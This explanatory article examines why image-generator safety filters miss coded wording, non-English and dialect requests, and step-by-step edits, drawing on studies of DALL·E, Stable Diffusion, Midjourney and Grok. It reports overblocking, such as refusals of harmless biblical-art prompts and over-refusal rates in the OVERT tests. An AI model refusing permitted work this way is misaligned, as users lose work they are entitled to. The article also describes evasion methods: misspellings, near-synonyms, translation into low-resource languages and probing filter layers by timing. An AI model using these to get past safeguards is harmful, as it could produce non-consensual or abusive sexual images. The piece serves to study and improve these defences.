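# Why safety filters on AI image generators miss coded wording, mixed-language requests and step-by-step edits

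## What does a safety filter on an image generator check?

An AI image generator is a program that turns a written request, with or without an uploaded picture, into a new picture. These programs came into wide use in 2022. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with one company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Image generators can produce sexual pictures, including pictures of real people who never agreed to appear in them. Using AI to make a real, clothed person appear undressed is called nudification. Most companies that run image generators forbid at least some of this material and enforce the rule with safety filters, which are automatic checks that block or change a request or the resulting picture.

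A commercial generator usually has several filters, which run at different points between the prompt and the delivered picture. Some check only the prompt and others only the picture, so what a filter can catch depends heavily on where it runs.

### From typed words to finished picture

A prompt filter checks the words of a request before any picture exists. The simplest kind uses a blocklist and refuses any request that contains a word on it. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025), a study of OpenAI's DALL·E generators, gives "naked" as an example of a blocklisted word. A filter with that word on its list would refuse a request for a candle with a naked flame. Adding more words to the list would not fix this, and some lists are very long. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, offers more than 37,000 keywords linked to child sexual abuse material, in several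 languages, to services with messaging, search or a prompt box (*Trust and Safety Resources and Tools*, 2020).

A text classifier works from examples instead of a list. Its developers train a model on text that people have labelled as permitted or prohibited. The model then scores each new request, usually from 0 to 1, on how strongly it resembles the prohibited examples. The words "chapel" and "candle" affect the score along with "naked", so the request should score low.

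OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier of this type, which outside developers can use for free. The classifier returns a score and a yes-or-no flag in each of thirteen categories. The "sexual" category applies to both text and pictures, and OpenAI defines it as content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or that promotes sexual services, excluding sex education and wellness. The category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so a developer who relies on this classifier alone gets no dedicated score for such content in a picture. Villa and colleagues concluded that OpenAI did not use this classifier as a filter in DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3.

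In many newer systems, a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, handles the request next. It rewords and lengthens what the user typed, because image models draw better from a detailed description. This step is known as prompt rewriting. For example, the language model might add a stone wall and a draught to the candle request. If its developers have trained it to decline harmful requests, it can also refuse or write a milder version, so rewriting serves as a defence as well. The outcome depends partly on chance. Villa and colleagues saw DALL·E 3 refuse a request on one occasion and accept identical wording on another. For a system built this way, measuring how often a request gets through is therefore more useful than relying on a single trial.

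Before the image model can use the words, an encoder converts them into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the request as a point in space. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together. A filter can then compare the request with the embeddings of phrases already known to be harmful. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

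The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. If the value for any stored phrase is too high, the filter refuses the request. Because the words don't have to match, this comparison can catch a paraphrase that a blocklist would miss. However, it will miss a harmful request that the encoder places far from the stored phrases.

Developers can also reduce prohibited output through the image model's training. They can remove sexual pictures from the training data, so the model has fewer examples to learn from, or train the model to avoid producing such pictures. This is not strictly a filter, because nothing inspects the request, but it leaves fewer prohibited pictures for the filter to find.

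The remaining filter is the image classifier, a model that scores the finished picture for prohibited content. If the classifier receives only the picture, it scores the same picture the same way however the user worded the request. Some developers also give it the request so that it can assess the two together.

Villa and colleagues inferred which of these layers OpenAI used in two versions of DALL·E. DALL·E 2 had a blocklist followed by a second prompt filter, which possibly compared embeddings. DALL·E 3 had a language model that refused or rewrote requests, and probably an image classifier at the end. DALL·E 3 accepted some requests that DALL·E 2 refused, so OpenAI had not simply added layers to the older set. Newer models have replaced both versions, so these findings are evidence about possible filter designs rather than about what OpenAI uses today.

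### The layers in current generators

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* outlines the layers the company uses for its recent models. A language model first checks the request against the company's policy and can refuse it. A "safety reasoning model", which takes in both text and pictures, then examines everything sent to the image model. The same safety model examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The outline includes neither a blocklist nor an embedding comparison. OpenAI also filters the training data, using classifiers to reduce explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor.

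Uploaded pictures need separate checks. OpenAI compares them with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known child sexual abuse images. Uncatalogued images have no hash to match, so the company also runs a classifier from Thorn that estimates whether an upload is new abuse material. An ordinary holiday photograph rightly passes both checks, but combining it with a particular request may produce an abusive edit. OpenAI's listed safeguards for Images 2.5 include analysing the picture and the request together.

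*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) describes similar safeguards for Google's image model Nano Banana 2: classifiers that check the request, moderation of the finished picture and an image model trained to avoid prohibited content. The paper was written by outside testers and is less detailed than OpenAI's account of its own system.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for the combined effect of the layers. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to provoke violations of all kinds, including sexual content, and generated the pictures. A grading model judged the results, and the consensus of ten judgements determined which pictures broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of those the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught. It did this for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. Thinking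 mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image layer caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| At least one layer caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both layers missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

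In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 violating pictures that the image layer missed. That is 69%, compared with 77% of all violating pictures. The second check therefore helps a great deal, though slightly less than it would if the two layers made their mistakes independently, because some cases seem to be hard for both.

A filter's catch rate alone is a poor guide to how many violating pictures reach the user. The filters missed a much larger share of violating pictures in thinking mode, one in eight, than in standard mode. Yet violating pictures that got past both layers made up almost the same share of all pictures, 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the filters had fewer violations to catch.

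OpenAI relies on blocking far more for sexual content than for most other categories. When it tested the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, 87.7% of the prompts meant to produce hateful images led to a safe picture, compared with 10.4% of sexual prompts. The filters blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and 0.52% led to a violating picture that a user would have seen. OpenAI does not separate requests blocked before generation from pictures blocked afterwards, so the results cannot show what the image model would have drawn without the filters. OpenAI also gives no sample size, but the published percentages fit a small set of 193 sexual prompts, in which 0.52% is one picture. Images 2.0 produced violating pictures for 2.07% of the same prompts, which would be four pictures, but the difference is not statistically significant by OpenAI's own test.

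### Thresholds, misses and overblocks

The filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold, which someone has to choose. If a swimwear advertisement scores 0.40 for sexual content and an explicit picture scores 0.90, a threshold of 0.50 separates them correctly. A threshold of 0.30 would also block the advertisement, which is an overblock (permitted content refused). A threshold of 0.95 would let the explicit picture through, which is a miss (prohibited content allowed). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better classifier can reduce both.

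The choice of threshold can determine whether an attack succeeds. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran one image model with the same moderation classifier at two thresholds for sexual content, 0.85 and 0.05. Attacks that sometimes succeeded at 0.85 never succeeded at the stricter threshold of 0.05. The stricter threshold would also block many pictures that nobody objects to.

Developers describe these errors with recall, the share of prohibited content that the filter catches, and precision, the share of its refusals that are right. Both change with the threshold, so developers sometimes report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. OpenAI reports 0.950 for its free classifier on sexual text, 0.872 on sexual text involving minors and 0.637 on threatening harassment. These figures do not apply directly to live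 use, because precision depends on how common prohibited content is, and such content is usually much rarer among real requests than in a test set.

An invented example shows how strong this effect is. A generator receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% are prohibited. Its filter catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

| Invented example | Prohibited requests | Permitted requests | All requests |
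|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Let through | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 500 prohibited requests and refuses 19,800 permitted ones. Only 9,500 of its 29,300 refusals, about a third, are right. A refused request is therefore probably one the rules allow, even though the filter catches 95% of prohibited requests and wrongly refuses only 2% of permitted ones. This happens because the base rate, the share of requests that are prohibited, is low. Permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong refusals. If only 0.1% of requests were prohibited, fewer than one refusal in twenty would be right.

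Suppose the operator raises the threshold, and the filter now catches 90% of prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Overblocks fall from 19,800 to 4,950, but misses double from 500 to 1,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does compared with an overblock, and measuring the filter can't determine that. An operator may reasonably accept many overblocks to prevent one sexual picture of a child, but far fewer to prevent a risqué cartoon.

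OpenAI's two system cards report misses but give no rate of overblocks, and every prompt in the tests described above was an attempt to produce a violation. OpenAI also warns that the test results don't show how many misses occur in ordinary use. At 4 billion images a week, one miss per million images would mean 4,000 misses a week.

An average can also hide a filter's higher miss rate for some groups of people. In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for child sexual abuse images, with a model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* that the classifier's main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test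 images resemble real cases, the classifier protects Black children much less than others. Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because organisations need them to choose thresholds and decide when a person should review a case, and developers of rival classifiers have not published theirs.

### Failed filters, absent filters and permissive rules

A filter fails when it lets through content that the operator forbids and uses the filter to stop. The errors counted above are of this kind. A sexual picture from an AI generator does not by itself prove that a filter failed, because the operator may allow such pictures or have no filter for them.

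Sometimes there was no filter. Anyone can download the image model Stable Diffusion, and its image classifier is a separate model, described in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers decide whether to use the classifier. If they leave it out, nothing scores the picture, so a better classifier would not have changed the result. A filter can also cover some types of content but not others. Villa and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Stable Diffusion's filter mainly stopped sexually explicit pictures and often let violent or disturbing ones through.

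In other cases the operator's rules permit the content. If a service allows nude pictures of fictional adults, its filter has not failed when the generator produces one, even if critics object to the rule. Adjustable settings make failures harder to judge from outside. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-Image models offered them a default moderation level and a much more permissive "low" level. A picture that passes at the low level may still break OpenAI's usage policies, but it isn't evidence that the default filter would have allowed it.

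Better training data or a lower threshold may fix a filter that misses what it should catch, but developers have to add a filter where none exists and rewrite a rule that allows too much. Public arguments tend to treat these three problems as one, as in the dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Even where a filter is in place and the rule is clear, sexual content still gets through in several recurring ways. Coded wording (euphemism, slang, altered spelling or indirect description) expresses a prohibited request in terms that a prompt filter does not match or scores too low to block. Filters can also miss requests in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training models, or in two languages within one sentence, known as code-mixing, because their developers did most of their safety training in English. In step-by-step editing, a user reaches a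 sexualised picture through a series of separate changes, each of which can stay below the filter's threshold when checked alone.

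## Why does coded wording get through?

Coded wording gets through when the image generator has learned which pictures go with an expression but the prompt filter does not treat that expression as a sign of prohibited content. Developers train the generator on enormous numbers of captioned pictures from the web, and the captions include slang, jokes, misspellings, brand names and film titles. The filter draws on a much smaller and tidier collection, either a list of words that staff compiled or a set of requests that people labelled as permitted or prohibited.

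Suppose, as a harmless example, that an operator wants to keep candles out of its pictures. Its blocklist contains "candle", and its text classifier was trained on requests that mention wicks and wax. A user asks for a birthday cake at the moment of the wish. The request contains no blocked words, and the classifier gives it a low score. But the generator was trained on thousands of birthday photographs, most of them with lit candles, so it draws candles.

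A prompt filter misses a request when it lets it through and the generator draws prohibited content. It overblocks when it stops a request that would not have produced such content. A perfect filter would block exactly the requests that lead to prohibited images. Developers can inspect what a filter blocks, at least when it works from a list, but nobody can write out every request that would produce prohibited content, because that depends on everything the generator learned from its training captions. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper about getting past filters, uses the term "filter-generator discrepancy" for the difference between the requests a filter blocks and the requests that produce prohibited content.

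### What Midjourney users typed

Most research on coded wording uses prompts that researchers wrote for a test. Carla Moriarty, a linguist at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, came across coded wording in ordinary use. In the master's thesis *Prompting A Beautiful Young Woman* (2025), Moriarty set out to study gender stereotypes in a corpus of 7.4 million prompts to Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

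Moriarty searched the prompts with AntConc, a program that finds patterns in large collections of text. The search started from gendered and neutral nouns for people and the adjectives that accompany them, as Moriarty (2024) explained in *Beautiful, young, white, and blonde* while the research was under way. Moriarty then examined selected pictures closely. Prompts asked for women twice as often as for men. They focused on women's appearance but included more about what men were doing.

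The research also uncovered the coded wording, which Moriarty named "algotext". Midjourney's guidelines forbid nudity and sexualised imagery, and its filter blocks certain words. In *How AI-generated images are reinforcing gender stereotypes*, an article about the research, Moriarty describes several ways in which users got around those blocks. Some changed the spelling of a banned word, which in the candle example would be "candel". Some named something that the generator associates with a sexualised look, as the birthday cake would be for the candle. Others chose a permitted near-synonym, which would be "taper".

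Altered spelling gets past a blocklist because the list matches exact strings of letters. The generator can still respond to it, since its encoder breaks unfamiliar words into fragments and web captions contain many misspellings. An indirect reference is harder for any text filter to catch. Its words have no sexual meaning in a dictionary, and they are linked to sexual content mainly through the pictures that appeared with them, which are missing from the training data of a text-only filter. A text classifier may give a near-synonym a raised score because its meaning is close to that of the explicit word. But people also use near-synonyms in ordinary requests, and a threshold low enough to catch the sexual uses would block many of those requests too.

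The corpus is strong evidence that people use coded wording. Moriarty found one misspelling of a banned word used so often that typing errors are an unlikely explanation. Near-synonyms are more ambiguous, because a person who typed an ordinary word may have meant it in its ordinary sense. Moriarty reports that such prompts often produced revealing or nude pictures of women, so some users may have received sexualised pictures they had not asked for.

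A collection of prompts can't show how often coded wording succeeds, because Midjourney checks pictures as well as words. In the personal blog post *Midjourney*, Boucher quotes a notice that "the prompt you entered was deemed safe" but that the service had blocked the picture. Midjourney may also have blocked pictures made from some of the prompts in Moriarty's corpus. The selected pictures show that other prompts got through, but the case study gives no success rate.

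### Slang, insiders and the generator's vocabulary

Moriarty took the name from "algospeak", the altered language that people use on social media to avoid automatic moderation. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, studied it as a way to contest and evade moderation by algorithm. Algospeak usually has a broad audience, so it has to stay understandable. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) treats this as a trade-off in which writers try to keep their meaning clear while making detection as unlikely as possible.

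With an image generator, the trade-off changes because no other person has to understand the expression, and the user can see within seconds whether it works. The generator's training still limits which coded expressions can work. If an expression is missing from that training, the picture has little to do with what the user meant.

This also means that new slang starts to get banned images through when developers train the next generator on text and pictures that include the word but don't update the filter, not as soon as someone coins it. It can happen sooner if a language model rewrites prompts, because it can turn slang that was not in the image model's training data into a plain description. The same language model could instead recognise the slang and refuse the request. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* tested language models on recovering the meaning of altered text and on detecting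 that it broke a rule.

When platforms ban particular terms, users invent new ones to avoid the bans. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), a paper on videos that promote eating disorders, calls this algospeak "a self-compounding problem". Some users also switch to images and sounds, which a text filter does not process. Even a blocklist that was complete when written therefore goes out of date, and slang in other languages adds more terms to track.

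Some expressions are old but familiar only to insiders. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) collects symbols, gestures and phrases that cause offence in one region but look unremarkable elsewhere, and uses them in 10,709 image prompts covering six regions. A language model scored each prompt for harm from 0 to 10, with and without instructions to judge as an anthropologist of the region. Its scores averaged 0.82 points lower without those instructions. The two sets of scores were close on 2,648 comparison prompts whose harm can be recognised without local knowledge.

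The same model produced both sets of scores, and the regional instructions did not explain the individual prompts. At least part of the gap therefore arose because the model did not apply knowledge it already had until it was given those instructions. This is encouraging because developers can change a filter's instructions more easily than its training. The evidence on sexual content is limited, though, since only 681 of the 10,709 prompts fell in that category. The gap was largest for political, hateful and religious material.

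### What a second layer caught

Altered spelling is the only kind of coded wording with a direct test of separate layers. Villa and colleagues ran this test on DALL·E 2 by timing its refusals. They chose 25 words and names that the system rejected, including the names of political leaders, and changed at least one letter in each. They then sent the original and altered versions in turn, five times each, and compared the median response times.

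DALL·E 2 refused every original prompt within a quarter of a second, which is consistent with a quick blocklist search. It also refused every altered version, but more slowly. The altered spellings evidently passed the blocklist before a later filter stopped them.

A longer blocklist could not have done the second filter's job. Replacing one character of a six-letter word with any other letter or digit gives 6 × 35 = 210 variants, and replacing two gives 18,375. The second filter didn't need a list of them. If it compared embeddings, as Villa and colleagues thought possible, and used the image model's encoder, it would probably recognise any misspelling close enough to the original for the generator to draw correctly. Sharing an encoder removes much of the mismatch between filter and generator for altered spelling, but less of it for indirect reference, because the encoder may place "birthday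 cake" far from "candle" even though the finished picture contains both.

So a second layer helps to the extent that it catches requests the first one misses. The test covered only 25 terms on a model that OpenAI has since replaced. All the altered versions stayed close to the originals, and the test did not include near-synonyms.

Adding a more capable layer can also introduce a new mismatch. Villa and colleagues found that the language model in DALL·E 3 sometimes interpreted a sentence differently from the encoder behind it, which let some harmful requests through. The language model's rewriting did make requests milder, cutting the median score for harmful text by 84% among 33 English test prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted. But that score came from a text classifier, which rates the words, and coded wording is difficult to filter because milder words can still lead to the same picture.

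### When the request contains nothing to catch

A well-informed reader could work out what a coded request means, but Mindgard, a British AI security start-up, has reported a failure that did not depend on hidden meaning. In June 2026 it told the BBC that a simple request had led ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that the technique also worked on Grok, and that the request never explicitly asked for such content.

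A prompt filter had nothing to catch in that request, and adding vocabulary to it would not have helped, because the sexual content came from what the models had learned in training and not from the user's words. Only a check on the finished picture could have caught that content reliably. Malwarebytes, a security company, pointed out that OpenAI's documentation describes both such a check and text classifiers, but neither stopped Mindgard's request.

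In OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.0, the image layer missed a sizeable minority of violating pictures, which makes its failure here less surprising. Those tests used other prompts, so the rates may not apply here. But if the prompt layer keeps letting through a request that produces violating pictures, even a fairly good image classifier will eventually miss one.

Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply, and OpenAI's first attempt to block the request was easy to get around, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised violent images*. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. "We've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt," the company said in a statement quoted in The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026).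 Mindgard's researchers replied that small changes of wording still worked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). If they are right, the new safeguards, like a blocklist entry, covered the known request but missed close variations of it.

The evidence on Grok is weaker. When Axios tried the request, Grok refused it repeatedly. Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed, and showed Axios a video of a successful attempt. Both accounts can be true. If, hypothetically, one attempt in twenty succeeded, a tester who tried ten times would still have about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals. SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, did not answer Axios' questions. Its terms of service warn that users may get sexual or violent output if they choose certain features or type suggestive language, but this warning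 doesn't cover users who get such pictures without asking for them.

*Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, covers a broader class of such failures, in which prompts that look harmless trigger unsafe or biased pictures. It calls these prompts "implicitly adversarial". The paper argues that people are good at finding them but their time is expensive, and that automated tests don't understand language in its social context well enough. Its method therefore uses prompts written by people as seeds for larger tests. The paper also finds that these failures harm users from underrepresented communities most. The person typing may not be trying to get past a filter, and may be the one the picture hurts.

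### What it costs to ban more words

Operators can add each newly discovered expression to the blocklist. Blocking an altered spelling stops few permitted requests, because few people type it innocently, but there are always more variants. Near-synonyms and indirect references are mostly ordinary words, and banning them blocks many permitted requests, which usually far outnumber the prohibited requests containing the same words.

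In *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words*, the art historian Benjamin Zweig (2025) describes giving DALL·E 2 the poet Prudentius's short descriptions of biblical paintings, written around the year 400. DALL·E 2 refused the Adoration of the Magi, a scene familiar from Christmas cards. Zweig traced the refusal to "virgin", "breast" and "womb", and got a picture only after replacing the first two words and deleting the third. The image service NightCafe refused the title "Massacre of the Innocents", a common subject in medieval and early modern art.

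DALL·E 2 drew "the crucifixion" when Zweig gave it the title, then refused a plain description of a man nailed to a cross with a wound in his side. Both prompts describe the same scene, so one of the two decisions was a mistake under OpenAI's rules. The generator had learned what the title looks like, while the filter apparently responded to the violent words in the description. Zweig's essay covers only a few prompts on systems that are now old, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

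In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured it on a larger scale. They assembled harmless prompts that resemble prohibited ones, rewrote them into plainly worded harmful versions, and sent both sets to five image systems. Each set contained about 200 prompts on sexual content.

| System | Harmless sexual-content prompts refused | Harmful sexual-content prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100.0% |
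| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100.0% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Four of the five systems refused almost every harmful request in plain language, so a longer list of plain words would barely have helped. They also refused between a third and two thirds of the harmless prompts. Ordinary users would have harmless prompts refused less often, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model often refused. Word lists don't explain all the refusals, since FLUX1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion relied on checks of the finished picture, and image classifiers also block harmless images.

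Cheng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording by having a language model reword the harmless prompts to avoid refusals. In the sexual category, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 36.5% to 7.0%, while refusals by Imagen 3 fell only from 68.0% to 50.5%. The rewording preserved the original meaning in only 66% of cases, so some of the drop came from asking for a different picture. Even so, the size of the drop for DALL·E 3 suggests that many of its refusals had depended on particular words.

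Across the systems and categories, safer handling of harmful prompts tended to come with more refusals of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would be a perfect match. The developer version of DALL·E 3 is a partial exception. Averaged over all nine categories, it refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and responded safely to more of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model to judge the request. On sexual content, it refused half as many harmless prompts as Imagen 3, but it refused 98.5% of the harmful ones rather than all of them.

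## Why do filters do worse in other languages and in mixed-language requests?

Prompt filters do worse in other languages because their developers train them mostly on English, while the models that generate the pictures can often interpret many languages. Coded wording gets through when the model understands a request that the filter doesn't recognize, and this mismatch tends to be larger outside English. Even someone who asks for a prohibited picture in plain words in their first language may get past a filter that would have stopped the same request in English. A filter may also refuse a harmless request because the user wrote it in dialect.

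A weaker filter leads to more sexual pictures when the generator handles the language better than the filter does. If the generator can't interpret the language either, it draws something unrelated, and letting the request through does no harm.

### A filter trained on English

A text classifier trained almost entirely on labelled English requests mainly learns which English words and phrases are suspicious, so its scores for other languages are unreliable.

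*Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (Pladet, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared scores for English prompts requesting prohibited pictures with scores for their Dutch translations. The scores came from Perspective API, a service that rates text for qualities such as threat and sexual content. The median score for the sexual prompts was 0.57 in English and 0.37 in Dutch, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block the typical English prompt and pass the typical Dutch one.

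The violent prompts give stronger evidence that language caused the difference, because Pladet scored them again after DALL·E 3 had rewritten them in English. Rewriting usually makes a prompt milder, and the median score for prompts originally in English fell from 0.19 to 0.10. But the median for prompts originally in Dutch rose from 0.04 to 0.14. DALL·E 3 is unlikely to have made the Dutch prompts more violent, so Perspective API had probably missed violence in the Dutch text that it detected in the English version.

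Language models that refuse requests have a similar weakness. Developers teach them to refuse partly by having people rate their answers. Villa and colleagues note that this training is usually in English and does not seem to carry over to other languages without extra work. Models learn to translate from a much larger body of general text, so they can translate a prohibited request accurately and still fail to refuse it. Prompt rewriting can then help the request through, as it can with new slang. DALL·E 3's language model, for example, had instructions to translate requests into English for the image model.

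Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested whether the mix of training data causes gaps of this kind. They repeatedly trained the same text classifier on a fixed number of prompts, varying the split between standard American English and five other varieties of English. The gap between the varieties followed the imbalance in the data, and training on equal amounts of each removed it. Languages differ far more than dialects do, so equal amounts of data might not close a gap between languages.

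### A generator that knows more than English

An image model can respond to foreign words even if its developers built it for English. Some of its training captions are in other languages, so its training data pairs foreign words with pictures of the things they name. The encoder also breaks unfamiliar words into fragments, which helps because related languages share many of them. The Italian word "candela" shares most of its letters with "candle", so an encoder trained mainly on English may place the two close together. But a blocklist that contains only "candle" will not match "candela", just as it would not match a misspelling. Pladet cites 2022 work by Millière, who combined words from different languages to manipulate image models.

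Shared fragments help less when a language uses a different script. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, translated 30 prompts for unsafe pictures into Chinese and had seven models generate ten pictures from each. Two were versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the other five were multimodal language models, which interpret text and generate pictures within one system. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation classifier to assess the results.

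Stable Diffusion produced no unsafe pictures from the Chinese prompts because it could not interpret them, not because it recognised them as harmful. It drew damaged or unrelated pictures instead. Three of the multimodal models produced unsafe pictures between 18% and 24% of the time, but even they handled Chinese prompts less well than English ones. Janus Pro's rate of unsafe pictures, for example, fell from 61% with the English versions to 20% with the Chinese ones.

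Leng and colleagues had switched off the external filters, so these figures describe what the generators would draw, not what a user would receive. They still matter to anyone who runs a filter. An English-only generator gives some protection against harmful requests in other languages because it handles those languages poorly. An operator who switches to a multilingual generator and keeps the same filter loses that protection.

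### DALL·E 3 in 27 languages

Villa and colleagues ran the broadest of these language tests on DALL·E 3, with its own safeguards in place. They took 42 prompts from earlier research on getting past filters and prepared them in 27 languages, including English. They tried each prompt with three opening instructions, one at a time, which gave 126 requests per language and 3,402 in all. The prompts covered several kinds of harm, so the results are not specific to sexual content.

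The study measured how much training text each language offers by counting its pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. English had about 1.27 billion pages, while the language with the fewest had about 14,000.

DALL·E 3 accepted 1,750 of the 3,402 requests, or 51%. It accepted 33 requests in English, which would be 26% if Villa and colleagues counted all 126. Acceptance tended to be higher in languages with fewer web pages, but it also varied much more among low-resource languages than among the others. DALL·E 3 accepted far more requests in only some of the low-resource languages than it did in English.

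This variation makes sense if a shortage of text in a language weakens a language model's ability both to recognize prohibited requests and to translate them. A model that fails to recognize a prohibited request is more likely to accept it, but if it also translates the request badly, the picture may be harmless. The combined effect will differ between languages, so the number of web pages in a language is only a rough guide to how well a filter will work.

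Villa and colleagues also ran an image classifier on the pictures that DALL·E 3 returned. They single out two low-resource languages, which led to more than 2.3 times and 1.4 times as many harmful pictures as English. These ratios come from small counts. The scale on the chart of harmful pictures ends at 20, so a ratio above 2.3 means that English produced eight at most. If it produced eight, the two languages produced about 19 and 11. Chance could easily explain the difference between 11 and 8. It is a less likely explanation for the difference between 19 and 8, but with 26 languages compared with English, one or two would probably stand out by luck.

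The acceptance rates are the more reliable result because they are based on thousands of requests. They show that DALL·E 3's safeguards worked less consistently in languages with little available text, but they don't measure how much more prohibited content reached users.

### Fewer blocks and fewer sexual pictures

Pladet's comparison of English and Dutch shows that a blocking rate can be misleading on its own. Pladet had chatbots write 500 sexual prompts in English and translate them into Dutch, then sent both sets to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 3. Pladet graded every resulting picture by hand, from 0 for no nudity to 5 for graphic sexual content.

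| Stable Diffusion 1.5, sexual prompts | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 500 | 500 |
| Blocked | 288 (57.6%) | 57 (11.4%) |
| Picture returned, no nudity | 162 (32.4%) | 432 (86.4%) |
| Picture returned, some nudity | 50 (10.0%) | 11 (2.2%) |

Stable Diffusion's filter blocked English prompts five times as often as Dutch ones, but the English prompts also led to more than four times as many pictures with nudity. The filter blocked fewer Dutch prompts largely because there was less to block. Stable Diffusion apparently handled Dutch too poorly to draw what the prompts described. Pladet describes the filter sometimes as a check on the words and sometimes as a check on the picture, but the model's published filter is an image classifier, so language can affect it only through the picture.

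Another of Pladet's measurements seems to contradict this, but it is weaker evidence than the hand grading. Pladet used CLIP, an encoder that places text and pictures in the same space, to score how closely each picture matched its prompt. The median scores for Stable Diffusion were almost equal, at 0.243 in English and 0.240 in Dutch. But Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to encode its prompts, so if CLIP encodes a Dutch sentence wrongly when the picture is generated, it will make the same error when it scores the match. The hand grading avoids this problem because the person doing it could see whether each picture was sexual.

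DALL·E 3 translated the Dutch prompts into English. It blocked nearly the same share of sexual prompts in both languages, 94.4% in English and 93.8% in Dutch. Only one of the pictures it returned, from an English prompt, showed even partial nudity. It blocked more of the violent prompts in Dutch, about two thirds compared with 45% in English.

The difference was larger when Pladet reworded the sexual prompts that DALL·E 3 had blocked and sent them again. DALL·E 3 returned 47 pictures from 474 English prompts and 93 from 470 Dutch ones. Only 4 of the English pictures and 7 of the Dutch ones showed any nudity, which is too few to show whether the filter is worse at stopping nudity in Dutch.

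Dutch is closely related to English and has plenty of text available, so DALL·E 3's good results in Dutch are weak evidence of how it handles low-resource languages. The Stable Diffusion results apply more widely because they show that a request can be accepted and still produce a harmless picture, which a test that counts only accepted requests would miss. Some of the extra requests that DALL·E 3 accepted in the low-resource languages Villa and colleagues tested probably led to harmless pictures too.

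### Dialect and regional slang

People writing in English can run into the same problem if their English differs from that in the training data. Kim and colleagues converted 4,616 prompts, about half of them harmful, from standard American English into African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. They compared how three text filters treated the versions.

One open-source classifier wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% of the same prompts in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation classifier instead missed harmful prompts. It caught 30.0% of them in standard English, and its catch rate fell by 4.6 and 3.1 percentage points in two of the dialects. In a smaller test, it also missed more harmful prompts in a regional dialect of German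 and in one of Arabic.

Dialect can therefore cause one filter to block harmless requests and another to miss harmful ones. The generator contributed little to the difference, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 handled the dialects about as well as standard English. For some speakers, the filter was two or three times as likely to flag a request for an ordinary picture that the generator could easily have drawn.

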